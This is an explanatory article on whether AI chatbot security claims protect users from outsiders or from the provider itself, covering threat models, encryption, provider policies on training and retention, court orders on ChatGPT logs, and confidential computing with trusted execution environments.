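# Protection from outsiders and protection from the provider in AI security claims

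## Who a safeguard is meant to stop

Information security means deciding who may read, change or use data and machines, and stopping everyone else. Companies that offer artificial intelligence (AI) over the internet rely on a few standard tools for this. Encryption scrambles data so that only the holder of a secret key can read it. Access controls check a person's permissions before opening a file, sandboxes limit what a program can reach, and secure hardware isolates part of a processor. Each tool stops some parties but not others. People who sell, buy and write about AI services often assume that a measure that keeps criminals out also keeps out the company running the service, or restrains the AI model itself.

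A speaker can call a system "secure" without naming an attacker, which makes it easy to confuse protection from outsiders with protection from the provider. In *Secrets and Lies*, the security writer Bruce Schneier asks two questions about any such claim: "Secure from whom?" and "Secure against what?" In one of his examples, a bank's system that stops fraud by customers may not stop fraud by merchants, tellers or the bank manager. A vendor who calls that system "secure" has not told the buyer which of these people it stops.

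### Threat models

Engineers answer Schneier's questions with a threat model, a statement of which attackers and attacks a safeguard should resist and which it leaves out. Rescorla and Korver (2003) give a standard account in *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*, a document from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical rules. They define a threat model by what the attacker is assumed to know, how much computing power they have, and how much of the system they control. The model identifies the threats that concern the designer and explicitly rules others out of scope, since nearly every system will fall to an attacker with enough money and patience.

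Rescorla and Korver's model for the internet gives the attacker almost total control of the network. The attacker can read, delete or change any packet of data, or forge new ones. But Rescorla and Korver assume that the computers at both ends of the conversation have not been compromised, because protecting people when one of them has been is, they wrote, "extraordinarily difficult". The model therefore does not address a user's worry about what the computer at the other end will do with the message.

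That is a big omission when the far end belongs to a large company with its own interests. In *Internet Threat Model Evolution*, a working draft, Arkko and Farrell (2020) argued that designers must also consider endpoints that are malicious, compromised, or have interests that differ from their users'. They counted legal coercion of central services among the growing pressures. Their clearest case was email. Encryption between mail servers had become common, yet some mail companies still used the content of messages for machine learning and ad targeting. Arkko and Farrell called the older model important and still valid. Part of their point was that it had succeeded, and that attackers turned to easier targets once most traffic was unreadable in transit.

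A good threat model therefore records the threats it does not address. W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft from the consortium that sets web standards, separates the threats a design addresses from those it leaves to whoever builds the product, those outside its scope, and those it inherits from other technology it depends on. Designers may accept a threat if they record that decision. The guide also calls for a list of the people and organisations the system affects, including people who never use it. The software engineer Gaynor warns in *Intro to threat modeling* that people often prepare for glamorous attackers and neglect the most immediate concerns.

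### The parties to an AI service

The user sends data to the service and receives an answer. The provider is the organisation that offers the service and may also have built the model. The host owns and runs the computers, and is often a cloud company that rents them to the provider. The hardware maker designs the chips. An outsider, such as a criminal hacker or another customer of the same cloud, has no authorised role in running the service. An insider has authorised access and uses it against the organisation's rules.

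One organisation can fill several of these roles. A company with its own data centres is both provider and host, so its promise that "the host cannot read your data" is a promise about itself. Documents also use different terms for these roles. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a joint paper by the security firm Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, names three parties: the model owner, the data owner and the "service provider", meaning the cloud company, which is called the host here. In its threat model, each party treats the other two as attackers. The model owner wants to stop anyone copying the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, and the data owner wants to protect the text.

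Security documents mostly treat the model as something to guard, but the model can also act. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe their privacy goal as a channel that only "the data owner and the AI model itself" can read. Including the model matters once it can do more than reply. Many current models work as agents that run programs, search the web, send messages and edit files. A model with such tools can pass on or change information without any action by the provider's employees. Encryption does not prevent this, because the model receives readable text. A sandbox is used to limit what the model can reach.

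In security, a party is called "trusted" if the protection fails when that party misbehaves, whether or not it deserves trust.

### What encryption and access control do

Encryption in transit protects data while it travels. On the web, the "s" in "https" indicates that it is in use. The user's device and the receiving server agree on secret keys, and anyone between them, from the owner of a café's Wi-Fi to a national intelligence agency, sees only scrambled bytes. If someone alters the bytes on the way, the server detects the change. When the message arrives, the server has to decrypt it to process it.

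Encryption at rest protects data on a disk or in a backup, so a thief who steals the disk without the key cannot read the data. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Guidance on cloud service cryptography (ITSP.50.106)* (2020) lists several ways to do it, all of which guard against unauthorised access to the physical disks, and cautions that some fail once an attacker has taken over the operating system or the application. These fail because the system decrypts data for a running application to read, and an intruder who controls the application receives the same readable copy.

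Access control software checks who is making a request, looks up what that person may do, and grants or refuses the request. It does this by applying rules and needs no secret code. It stops people who lack permission, but it can't restrain the people who set the permissions.

Ordinary encryption protects data while it is sent or stored, but does not protect it while it is being used. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, observes that a cloud server needs the unencrypted data to do almost anything useful with it. An AI model produces its answer by multiplying and adding numbers that represent the user's text and numbers that make up its weights. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, this computation therefore requires full access to the text, the weights and the output. Mathematical methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but in 2025 the two companies judged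 them too immature for AI at this scale. The industry's main alternative is the trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that hides running code and data from the rest of the machine. TEEs give the hardware maker a larger role, because keeping the host out depends on the maker's chip rather than on the host's good conduct.

### A patient note on rented machines

Suppose a doctor at a small clinic pastes a patient note into a chatbot and asks for a referral letter. The note includes a name, a diagnosis and a list of drugs. The provider runs the chatbot without TEEs, on machines it rents from a cloud company.

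The doctor's browser encrypts the note and sends it. A server under the provider's control decrypts it, and the provider's software may add its own instructions before passing the text to the model. While the model works, the note sits in readable form in the memory of a machine the host owns. The letter goes back to the clinic over the same encrypted connection. The provider then saves the exchange to a disk, encrypted with a key the provider holds. The provider's access rules let a few support staff open saved conversations.

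The table takes each safeguard alone. "Can" means technical ability: contracts and company policy may forbid what the machinery allows.

| Safeguard | Outsider | Rogue employee of the provider | Provider as an organisation | Host | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption in transit | Cannot read the note on its way, or alter it unnoticed | Can read or alter it after it arrives | Can read and alter it | Can reach it in the machine's memory | Reads it |
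| Encryption at rest | Cannot read a stolen disk; can read the note after taking over the running service | Cannot read the disk without access to the key | Can read and alter it, because it holds the key | Cannot read the disk without the key; can still reach the note in memory | Reads it |
| Access control | Cannot get in without a valid login | Cannot go beyond their own permissions | Can change the permissions | Can go around the rules, because it controls the machine beneath them | Can use only the files and tools its permissions cover |

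Together, the three safeguards provide a respectable defence against outsiders and a fair one against a dishonest employee. Any further safeguards the provider adds will do little to protect against the provider itself, which holds the keys and writes the rules, or against the host, which has the machine. The patient depends on all of these parties, despite never having used the chatbot, and may not know that the clinic uses one.

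According to guidance from the Canton of Geneva for its public institutions, there is a consensus that nothing legally prevents them from outsourcing data under a duty of secrecy if the data is encrypted and the supplier has no means of decrypting it. The guidance also acknowledges that encrypting data in transit, at rest and in use is not always technically possible. The clinic's chatbot does not meet Geneva's condition because the first server that receives the data can read it.

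### The employee and the organisation

The internal controls that a provider describes usually protect against its own staff, for example by logging each time somebody opens a conversation or by requiring a manager's approval. These controls help against a curious or bribed employee, and the Canadian guidance lists the bribery and coercion of people with access to keys among the threats an organisation must plan for. They do not protect against a decision by the organisation itself. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that even if the service guarding a model's encryption keys has correct rules, anyone allowed to edit those rules can technically decrypt the model. The same is true of user data.

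An organisation can read users' conversations without any wrongdoing by its staff, and a control against rule-breaking employees cannot prevent disclosure that the rules permit. Two users of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, allege in a proposed class action that outside contractors review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. If so, the company gave those contractors access. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) quotes court papers in which OpenAI answered a user's privacy claim by pointing out that it tells users in its terms that it may disclose their prompts to third parties.

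A court can also compel an unwilling organisation to keep and hand over data. In the copyright case between OpenAI and The New York Times, a US court ordered the company on 13 May 2025 to preserve its output logs. LexBlog's *Too Big to Preserve?* (2025) reports that the order covered data OpenAI would normally have deleted, some of it at a user's request. The court then required OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes them as a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024 that excluded business, education and API customers (the API is the interface through which other companies' software calls the model). OpenAI objected that this would invade its users' privacy, but a district judge rejected the objection, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright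 litigation*.

The order to preserve data covered API responses, but the sample ordered for disclosure did not include them. A clinic whose software called the model through the API could therefore have had its notes kept against its wishes but never shown to the other side.

Courts have continued to issue such orders. In December 2026 The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) reported that a federal judge had refused OpenAI's request to keep confidential the ChatGPT conversations linked to a school shooting in British Columbia, and had ordered their release with most redactions removed. There may be good reasons for disclosure in such a case. But it involved no hacker or rule-breaking employee, so a user could not have judged the risk of it from the company's record against either.

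### The mistake, stated exactly

A full security claim states which party a safeguard stops, what it stops that party from doing, and which other parts must work as intended for it to do so. It is a mistake to offer or accept evidence that a safeguard stops one party as evidence that it stops another, even if the safeguard is excellent and the evidence is sound.

Protection against one party sometimes implies protection against another. If a safeguard holds against someone with complete control of the host's machines, it also holds against a hacker who has broken into them, because the hacker has no power that the test left out. Pattern Labs and Anthropic reason this way when they assume an attacker who controls everything outside the TEE, whether through a cyberattack or as an insider. The common error is to infer the reverse, that a safeguard that stops a hacker also stops the company running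 the machines. Even the valid inference has limits, since a design that shuts out the host does not stop a thief who has the doctor's password.

Claims can go wrong in different ways that deserve different blame, and some are false. In 2020 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection regulator, alleged that the video-meeting company Zoom had advertised "end-to-end" encryption, including to healthcare providers, while its own servers held keys that could unlock customers' meetings. End-to-end encryption means that only the sender and recipients can read the content, not the platform. Zoom settled the case and denied any intent to deceive, but PhoneArena's *Zoom lied about using end-to-end encryption* quotes a company officer who acknowledged a "discrepancy" between the accepted definition and Zoom's use of the term. A 2015 Zoom blog post had promised that a hacker would get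 only a garbled transmission. Even if that were entirely true, it would cover only hackers, while the FTC's main complaint was about Zoom itself.

Other claims, such as "Your data is secure", are too vague to be false. "End-to-end" can become just as vague when writers use it loosely. The Canadian guidance recommends https for "end to end encryption" of data on its way to the cloud, although an https connection ends at a server, which then decrypts the data. The phrase there means protection from the network, while another government document uses it to mean protection from the platform.

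Readers can also misunderstand a claim that is true and precise. For example, a provider states that it encrypts data in transit and at rest, and the clinic's manager concludes that the provider cannot read the notes. The provider did not claim this, but it is more to blame for the misunderstanding if it knows that customers routinely draw that conclusion and leaves the wording unchanged.

A clinic may understand all of this and still choose to trust the provider. The provider has to process readable text to write the letter, it may guard its servers far better than a small clinic could, and a contract can limit what it keeps. This choice can look like the same error from outside, but it isn't one, because the clinic can name whom it is trusting and with what.

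Regulators may still overrule the choice. Mondaq's *EDPB releases recommendations for supplementary measures for transfers of personal data* explains that the European Data Protection Board, advising on transfers of personal data out of the European Union, could not identify an adequate extra safeguard for cloud companies that need data "in the clear", and thought contracts alone would usually fall short. The European Commission has since recognised US protection as adequate under a 2023 framework. Even so, CNIL's *Cloud*, a notice from France's data protection authority, recommends that large health databases and similarly sensitive records go only to providers subject exclusively to European law. CNIL assumes there that the provider can read the data, and is concerned with which governments could force it to do so.

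## Ordinary chatbots: encrypted, but readable by the company

A message to an ordinary chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude takes the same route as the doctor's note. Encryption protects it on its way to the provider's server, but after that, most limits on the provider are promises. Unlike a technical limit, a promise fails if the provider changes its mind and no one else can enforce it.

Most services save the conversation after the reply so that the user can return to it. Automated filters may scan it for signs of abuse, employees or contractors may read it, and the provider may train a later model on it before eventually deleting it. Encryption at rest does little to limit any of this, because the provider has the key and can decrypt the conversation even for uses its privacy policy forbids.

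### What five providers allow themselves

*You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compares the rules of five services: ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, xAI's Grok and the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Christakis, a law professor at University Grenoble Alpes, collected their privacy policies, terms, help pages and on-screen notices between 1 and 23 February 2026. He covered adults typing into free or paid consumer accounts, and left out business contracts, API access and voice. He did not audit the companies' actual practices, so the comparison shows only what each provider's rules allow. A provider may do less than that, or more if it breaks its own rules.

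On training, Christakis concluded that every major provider uses consumer chats by default. His details for DeepSeek are less definite than that headline.

| Service | Training on chats, February 2026 | What opting out costs or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | On for all consumer plans | The user keeps their history, but a thumbs-up or thumbs-down can release the whole conversation for training |
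| Gemini | Generally on while the "Keep Activity" setting is on | New chats no longer go into the saved history; Google still stores them for up to 72 hours |
| Claude | On since September 2025 | No stated loss of function; leaving it on extends storage from 30 days to five years, unless the user deletes the chat |
| Grok | On | The user keeps access, but a feedback click can override the choice |
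| DeepSeek | The policy permits it; the default is unclear | The policy mentions an opt-out but does not clearly describe how to use it |

Stanford researchers led by Jennifer King had reached a similar result with a different sample of 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six companies used chats for training by default, according to Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025). Some kept the data indefinitely, and some offered no way to opt out.

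If a provider trains on users' chats, an outsider who could never have intercepted a message might in principle receive part of it from a later model. Models sometimes memorise passages from their training data, and Christakis cites research in which leading commercial models reproduced thousands of words of it when prompted in certain ways. The chance of a leak is small for any one chat, since models mostly memorise text that appears many times in the data. Opting out of training guards against this, but the opt-out is a setting on the provider's system, and the user can't see whether the provider respects it.

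All five providers reserve the right to have people read conversations for safety, quality or support. Only Gemini's interface prominently warns users not to enter "confidential information or any data you wouldn't want a reviewer to see". Deleting a chat does not always delete the reviewer's copy, which one provider may keep for up to three years. Scores from automated safety checks can be kept for seven years.

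Advertising is a newer use. OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in February 2026, for logged-in American adults on its free and Go plans. It personalises the adverts by default and, if the user has turned on the memory feature, uses past chats to choose them. The other four presented their chatbots as free of adverts, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said there were "no plans whatsoever" for them in Gemini. His statement covers only present plans, so it is a weak assurance that Gemini will stay free of adverts.

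Each company also promises in some form not to sell user data, and Christakis accepts these promises as genuine. But in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, his summary of the work, he points out that a provider can refuse to sell chats and still pass them to cloud companies, analytics firms, customer-support systems and outside reviewers. Contracts and European law generally require those firms to follow the provider's instructions, but the user usually can't find out which of them see readable text. Gemini and Grok also exchange data with their owners' other services, so a chat may be shared more widely than its user expects.

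Christakis calls the protections available to consumers "overwhelmingly promise-based". He proposes a "Sealed Mode" for sensitive subjects such as health, in which chats would not be used for training or advertising, would be stored only briefly, and would be accessible to few staff. Most of these protections are also promises, though stricter and easier to audit than the present ones. Only one element in the full study, "cryptographic hardening", would make the provider unable to read a chat.

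### What users expect

Christakis found no large, representative survey of what users believe happens after they press "send", so it is unclear how many people take "encrypted" to mean that the company can't read their chats. The surveys he cites address the question only indirectly. In 2024, Consumer Reports asked more than 2,000 American adults what chatbot companies should be allowed to do. About 45% thought that the companies should never store health information, fewer than 29% accepted its use for training, and 5% accepted its sale or sharing for purposes such as targeted advertising. In a Deloitte survey of nearly 4,000 American consumers the same year, 62% of those who used generative AI were willing to discuss personal medical topics with a chatbot.

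Those answers record what people want, and someone can want privacy while knowing that a service doesn't offer it. British research measured understanding more directly and found that 76% of participants lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks, and many held "flawed or outdated conceptions" of what happens to their data. Christakis credits the 76% to one paper in an early footnote and to a different paper later, so the figure needs checking before anyone relies on it. It also measures understanding of privacy risks in general, so it could include people who have never thought about encryption.

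The "private" modes of ordinary chatbots, such as ChatGPT's Temporary Chat, Claude's Incognito mode and Grok's Private Chat, keep a conversation out of the visible history and out of training. Providers generally still store the conversation for a short time and can open it for security or abuse checks. Similarly, a web browser's private window mainly hides a person's browsing from others who use the same computer. These modes are a good choice for hiding a chat from a spouse, but they do much less to hide it from the provider. Meta's Incognito Chat has a similar name but runs in secure hardware.

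### The order to keep deleted chats

Users probably understand deletion better than any other control, and the preservation order in The New York Times's case against OpenAI suspended it. The Times and the other publishers in the case suspected that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls were especially likely to delete their chats. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang signed the order in May 2025, and it also required OpenAI to store the preserved logs separately. OpenAI objected that it would have to break its privacy commitments to millions of people who had no part in the case. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

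OpenAI normally removed deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. It told users that the order prevented this for ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and for most customers of its API. The order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, the Edu plan for universities, or API customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, under which OpenAI does not store their prompts and answers. OpenAI also said that only a small, audited team of legal and security staff could open the preserved data. This was a sensible control on employees, but OpenAI still kept chats that users had asked it to delete.

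The general duty lasted a little over four months. The parties agreed to end it, and on 9 October 2025 Wang ordered that OpenAI no longer had to preserve new logs from 26 September onward, except for certain accounts the publishers had identified. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved.

The order worked because OpenAI controlled deletion and could switch it off for everyone at once. Pressing "delete" sent OpenAI a request, which it would ordinarily have honoured.

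The conversations that OpenAI later had to hand over all dated from before December 2024. If OpenAI followed its stated practice, a chat from that period that a user deleted in January 2025, for example, no longer existed when the judge signed the preservation order. By keeping an ordinary retention promise, OpenAI would have protected that chat from disclosure as well as any cryptography could.

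### Unpublished research in a Claude account

Courts leave a public record, but a suspicion about what a provider does inside its own systems is much harder to settle, as a dispute between a biologist and Anthropic showed in autumn 2026.

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026) reports that Claude found a new enzyme system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 Claude agents searched DNA data for 21 hours and picked out a known type of enzyme that sits beside a partner gene and a long run of repeated DNA. The repeats resemble part of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing, but nobody yet knows what the new system does.

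Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, replied that his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. He told The New York Times that the team had not published its findings but had shared unpublished information with Claude, which it regularly used to write code and draft manuscripts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026). He worried that Anthropic had trained later models on that information. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that Mestre had also kept drafts of his doctoral dissertation in a private Claude account, and that he described Anthropic's result as "essentially the same finding".

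He did not allege deliberate copying, and said he could not demonstrate it. He thought it more plausible that people and existing knowledge had guided the search more than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies. Some evidence supports this view. Anthropic's technical report describes a first phase without human intervention and a second in which its authors directed the analysis. Other biologists knew of related systems, and earlier studies had already identified the enzyme. Two groups could well have found the same pattern independently, so the resemblance alone is weak evidence of a leak.

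Anthropic answered that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts" and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. The first claim could be true even though the company's consumer settings have, since September 2025, allowed training on chats unless the user opts out. Anthropic may never have used this permission, or it may have trained other models on user chats but not the one that ran the search. Other researchers have had little to fear so far if Anthropic never used the permission, but if it only left chats out of this model, their drafts may be in the training data for the next one.

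The second part of the answer concerns only one team, and the company has wider access than that team does. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes an internal tool for analysing real conversations in aggregate, which the company had run for three outside research groups. Anthropic built the tool to protect privacy, and there is no sign that the enzyme search used it. The tool shows that the company can process users' conversations on a large scale, even though most of its staff cannot open them.

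An outsider could check part of this. Mestre can establish when he wrote his drafts, which plan and settings he used, and whether he ever pressed a feedback button on the relevant chats. Once he publishes, other biologists can compare the two findings and read Anthropic's account of the search. They cannot inspect the list of data that went into the model or the log of who opened which conversation, which are the records that would settle the question. Anthropic could let an independent auditor examine them. Proof that Claude encrypts its traffic perfectly would not help, because Mestre was worried about Anthropic itself.

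A chatbot's own answer about the risk of leaks is poor evidence either way, because the model composes it from its training and instructions, not from its maker's records. Christakis asked all five of the services he studied about leaks of unpublished academic ideas. Every answer rated the risk as very low or extremely low and then recommended precautions, and DeepSeek's advised users to assume that others could read anything they typed. Christakis takes this contradiction as an admission.

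Research POP's *Could your chatbot reveal a research direction to a scientific rival?* (2026) recounts a similar suspicion among mathematicians that autumn. Tristan Buckmaster asked whether long work he and Levent Alpöge had done with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had contributed to a major result announced by OpenAI. OpenAI replied that its own investigation had ruled out any contribution from their recent Codex activity. Here again, the accused company held the evidence and reported on it. Mestre is responding by giving up Claude altogether, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026).

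### Saved chats that the provider cannot open

A provider can give up some of its access to stored conversations. The user's device creates a key and locks it with something that only the user has, usually a password. The device then encrypts the conversation and uploads it. The company can store the encrypted conversation and send it to the user's other devices, but cannot read it. A thief or a court that obtains the stored data also gets only encrypted text.

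This does not protect a prompt while the model is answering it, because the device still has to send the prompt to a server that can decrypt it. If the user reopens last month's conversation and asks a follow-up question, the device decrypts the earlier messages and sends them again, because the model needs them as context.

Lumo, a chatbot that the Swiss encrypted-email company Proton launched in July 2025, works this way. Proton stores conversations using what it calls "zero-access encryption" and says that it keeps no logs of them and does not train on them. It also encrypts each prompt so that only its model servers can open it. Soon after the launch, the technology writer David Gerard objected that Lumo was not end-to-end encrypted, though people who knew Proton for its email might assume it was, and that Proton had called it open source without releasing the code to justify the term.

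Proton acknowledges in its description of the design that the model must see the prompt, and that the company relies on discarding the text afterwards and running the servers itself. Proton has also published code for its apps, which outsiders can use to check how a device encrypts the saved history, provided that the app Proton delivers matches that code. They cannot use it to confirm what a server does with a prompt.

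The criticism and the reply concern different moments. A technical limit prevents Proton from reading last month's chat unless the user reopens it. Today's prompt, however, is readable on Proton's machines, and users have only Proton's word that it doesn't keep a copy. Proton can therefore fairly say that it cannot read saved Lumo chats, but not that it cannot read chats at all. The protection for saved chats addresses most of the concerns of someone who mainly fears a future breach or a demand for old records.

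### What promises can do

Zero retention makes a similar trade by contract. The provider reads the prompt, answers it and agrees to store nothing, sometimes with exceptions for legal duties or suspected abuse. The customer usually can't verify this. But if the provider keeps the agreement, the protection is as firm as any technical limit, because nobody can later steal, review or train on text that no longer exists. The 2025 preservation order did not cover OpenAI customers with such agreements. A court could try to make a provider start recording conversations, though that would be a greater demand than ordering it to stop deleting them.

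A contract can protect customers even when the provider is able to read their data. A hospital or law firm can negotiate penalties, audits and notice of breaches, and it can sue. Providers also tend to treat these customers better from the start. King's team found that they typically leave business users' data out of training. Christakis, who is critical of vague assurances, calls the legal limits on a provider's suppliers "real safeguards". Regulators can punish a false promise even when no customer has the means to sue, as the FTC's case against Zoom showed. A large company that secretly broke its word would also need many employees to keep quiet, and some of them would have good reasons to talk.

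Internal controls such as approvals and access logs make casual snooping risky, and for many users a curious or careless employee is a more likely danger than a decision by the board. Letting providers read some conversations also helps users and the public, because providers can then investigate fraud and abuse. Christakis does not ask providers to give up safety monitoring.

Consumers get the weakest version of these protections, because the provider writes the terms and can change them without changing its encryption. Until September 2025 Anthropic did not train on consumer chats unless the user had submitted feedback. It then turned the training setting on by default and gave existing users until 28 September to accept the new terms. In January 2026 X expanded the definition of "Content" in its terms to include what users type into Grok and what Grok replies, which put both under a broad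 licence for X to reuse them.

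## Confidential computing: what the hardware makers promise and exclude

Encryption in transit and at rest doesn't protect data while the server is working on it in readable form. In an ordinary chatbot, only the provider's promises protect it then. Confidential computing builds some limits on access to that data into the processor, where a change of policy cannot remove them. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, defines it as protecting data in use by "performing computation in a hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment" (TEE). An attested TEE can prove to a remote client what software it is running.

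Pattern Labs and Anthropic also quote the Consortium's goal, which is to reduce what a platform's "owner/operator/pwner" can reach inside a TEE until such access is "not an economically or logically viable attack during execution". "Pwner" is hackers' slang for someone who has taken control of a machine. Because the list includes the owner, the goal covers the host organisation as well as its staff and intruders. But the standard is partly economic, so an attack may remain possible if it costs more than it is worth.

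Schneier describes trusted execution environments (TEEs) as separating who runs the chip from who secures it and who controls the data. Chip makers such as Intel, AMD and NVIDIA secure the chip.

### From encrypted memory to a released key

Suppose the clinic's provider moves its chatbot into a TEE on the machines it rents. ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from France's national cybersecurity agency, explains how this would work. The program's data stays encrypted in the server's ordinary memory. The processor decrypts the part it needs with a key reserved for the program, works on it in isolation from everything else on the machine, and encrypts the result before writing it back. The hardware never gives the key to other software, including the host's operating system, so an administrator who copies the memory gets only encrypted data.

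The clinic can't see any of this, and the host could run the same program on an unprotected machine and claim otherwise. Remote attestation addresses that problem. As the program starts, the hardware computes a hash of it, called the measurement, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single byte. The hardware then produces a report with the measurement, the processor's model and identifier, and the version of its firmware (the maker's built-in software). It signs the report with a secret key held in the chip, and the maker vouches for that key with a certificate.

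The client, here an app on the doctor's computer, checks the signature and follows the certificates back to the maker's published root key. If both are valid, a genuine chip produced the report. The app then compares the measurement with the one it expects and stops if they differ. The report can also carry a public key whose matching private key exists only inside the TEE. The app uses this public key to set up an encrypted connection, so the patient note stays unreadable until it reaches the program in the TEE.

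The model's weights enter the TEE in a similar way. The provider stores them encrypted and leaves the key with a key service. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reference design, the program in the TEE sends its signed report to the key service, which checks it and returns the key in a form that only that TEE can open. The key has to come last because the program starts out unencrypted, so anyone at the host can read it and any secret the provider put in it.

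A matching measurement shows that the expected program is running, but someone still has to read the code to learn what it does. The measurement may also miss some of the code. ANSSI found that cloud companies supply the first software that runs in a confidential virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a TEE, sharing a physical server with others), and often don't let customers inspect or replace it. A customer who wants to rule out tampering by an administrator has to check every stage of the start-up. In October 2025 ANSSI judged this impossible on the confidential virtual machines cloud companies then offered, but possible, with expert help, on physical servers that customers control themselves.

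ANSSI thought Intel's older product, SGX, was generally better in this respect. SGX protects part of a single program, so there is less code to check. But according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, Intel will phase out SGX in favour of TDX, which protects whole virtual machines. AMD's equivalent is SEV-SNP. Developers like this newer type because they can move an existing application into it without rewriting it.

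Attestation also does not establish where a machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on the protocol that ties an attestation report to an encrypted connection. The researchers found that a client could verify a legitimate server and still send its data to a compromised one. None of the seven methods they tested for binding the report to the connection prevented this. The flaw affected several products, including Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp. ANSSI had encouraged suppliers to adopt protocols of this kind nine months earlier.

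### Extending the protection to GPUs

AI models mostly run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which are separate from the main processor. A TEE that covers only the main processor would leave the note exposed once the model began to work on it.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to protect data on a GPU. The first uses a GPU with its own isolation, encryption and attestation, such as NVIDIA's H100. Data reaches the GPU encrypted, and the GPU decrypts it only in its private memory and turns off its debugging tools while it works. In one version of this design, only the GPU can decrypt the data. In another, a trusted execution environment (TEE) on the main processor decrypts the data and encrypts it again for the GPU, so the client depends on both chips. The second approach treats an ordinary GPU as an extension of the main processor's TEE. Data then travels between the two chips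 unencrypted, and their paper calls this approach "not airtight".

The largest models are spread over many linked GPUs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's paper does not cover the security of those links, so it does not establish whether a whole cluster is as well protected as one chip.

### ANSSI's four attackers

ANSSI asks users to decide which attackers they face before choosing a design, and it describes four. The mildest is another tenant, a customer whose software runs on the same physical server. ANSSI expects ordinary virtual machines to stop this attacker adequately, but it still recommends confidential ones as a second layer because they make it harder for a tenant to exploit flaws in the host's software.

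The second attacker is a malicious administrator of the host's system, such as a "rogue employee or partner", who can start, change and inspect whatever runs on the machine. Confidential computing exists mainly to stop this attacker, and ANSSI knows of no other hardware protection on the market that tries to. For it to work, ANSSI says, the customer must attest all the code in the trusted computing base (everything that has to behave correctly for the protection to hold) and harden the program against a machine the attacker controls. Hardening is needed because ordinary operating systems are designed on the assumption that the hardware behaves correctly, and an administrator can exploit that assumption.

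Customers of the big clouds could not meet the first condition, and researchers have repeatedly broken programs that failed to meet the second. ANSSI therefore concluded that confidential computing is "not secure enough" to protect data against a hostile administrator who makes targeted, active attacks. It reached this conclusion partly because researchers had regularly bypassed these protections in the ten years since they appeared. It also noted that none of the main platforms had gone through a Common Criteria evaluation, the standard international certification for security products, and that no such evaluation yet existed for this use.

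The third attacker has physical access to the server and can read or alter the signals between its parts. The fourth is the chip's manufacturer, or someone in its supply chain, who might obtain copies of the secret keys in the hardware. ANSSI's fourth group also includes states that can coerce suppliers. ANSSI offers no technical remedy within confidential computing for either attacker, because the hardware makers exclude both from the threats their products are meant to resist.

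ANSSI's example of a physical attacker is "a malicious CSP", meaning a cloud service provider acting as an organisation, and its example of a malicious administrator is one dishonest employee. Under this classification, confidential computing is designed to stop the dishonest employee but not the provider itself, because the hardware makers exclude physical attackers. ANSSI tells anyone who fears targeted attacks by their cloud provider to choose one they trust or to use their own hardware in a guarded place.

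ANSSI calls confidential virtual machines "a net benefit in most cases" and wants users to turn them on. They prevent an administrator from simply reading a customer's memory, and they hinder malware that has gained high privileges on the host. But ANSSI objects to relying on them against a host the customer believes is hostile.

ANSSI is most critical of what cloud companies call "confidential services", in which the company runs the software in TEEs on the customer's behalf. The company stays in full control, many users share the service, and in ANSSI's view "it is never possible for the user to meaningfully attest it". Customers should treat such a service as cautiously as the non-confidential version.

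A chatbot in a TEE fits that description closely, since the clinic neither writes nor installs the program that reads its notes. But "never" may be too strong. Pattern Labs and Anthropic argue that users can verify a service someone else runs if its code is open and outsiders can confirm that the running program was built from that code. ANSSI recommends similar openness for the software that hosts put into confidential virtual machines. ANSSI was right to distrust the label, because it guarantees neither condition. A provider that wants to be an exception has to show that it meets both. Google, Meta and Apple each present a private inference system as doing more than an ordinary confidential service.

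### What physical attackers achieved

ANSSI's paper is dated 1 October 2025, and that autumn academics showed how little money a physical attacker needs. KU Leuven announced Battering RAM, an attack its researchers had developed with colleagues in Britain. Researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University produced WireTap (SecurityWeek, *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*) and extended that work to newer machines in TEE.fail (SecurityWeek, *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*). A year later, researchers at KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google reported a fourth attack in *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026).

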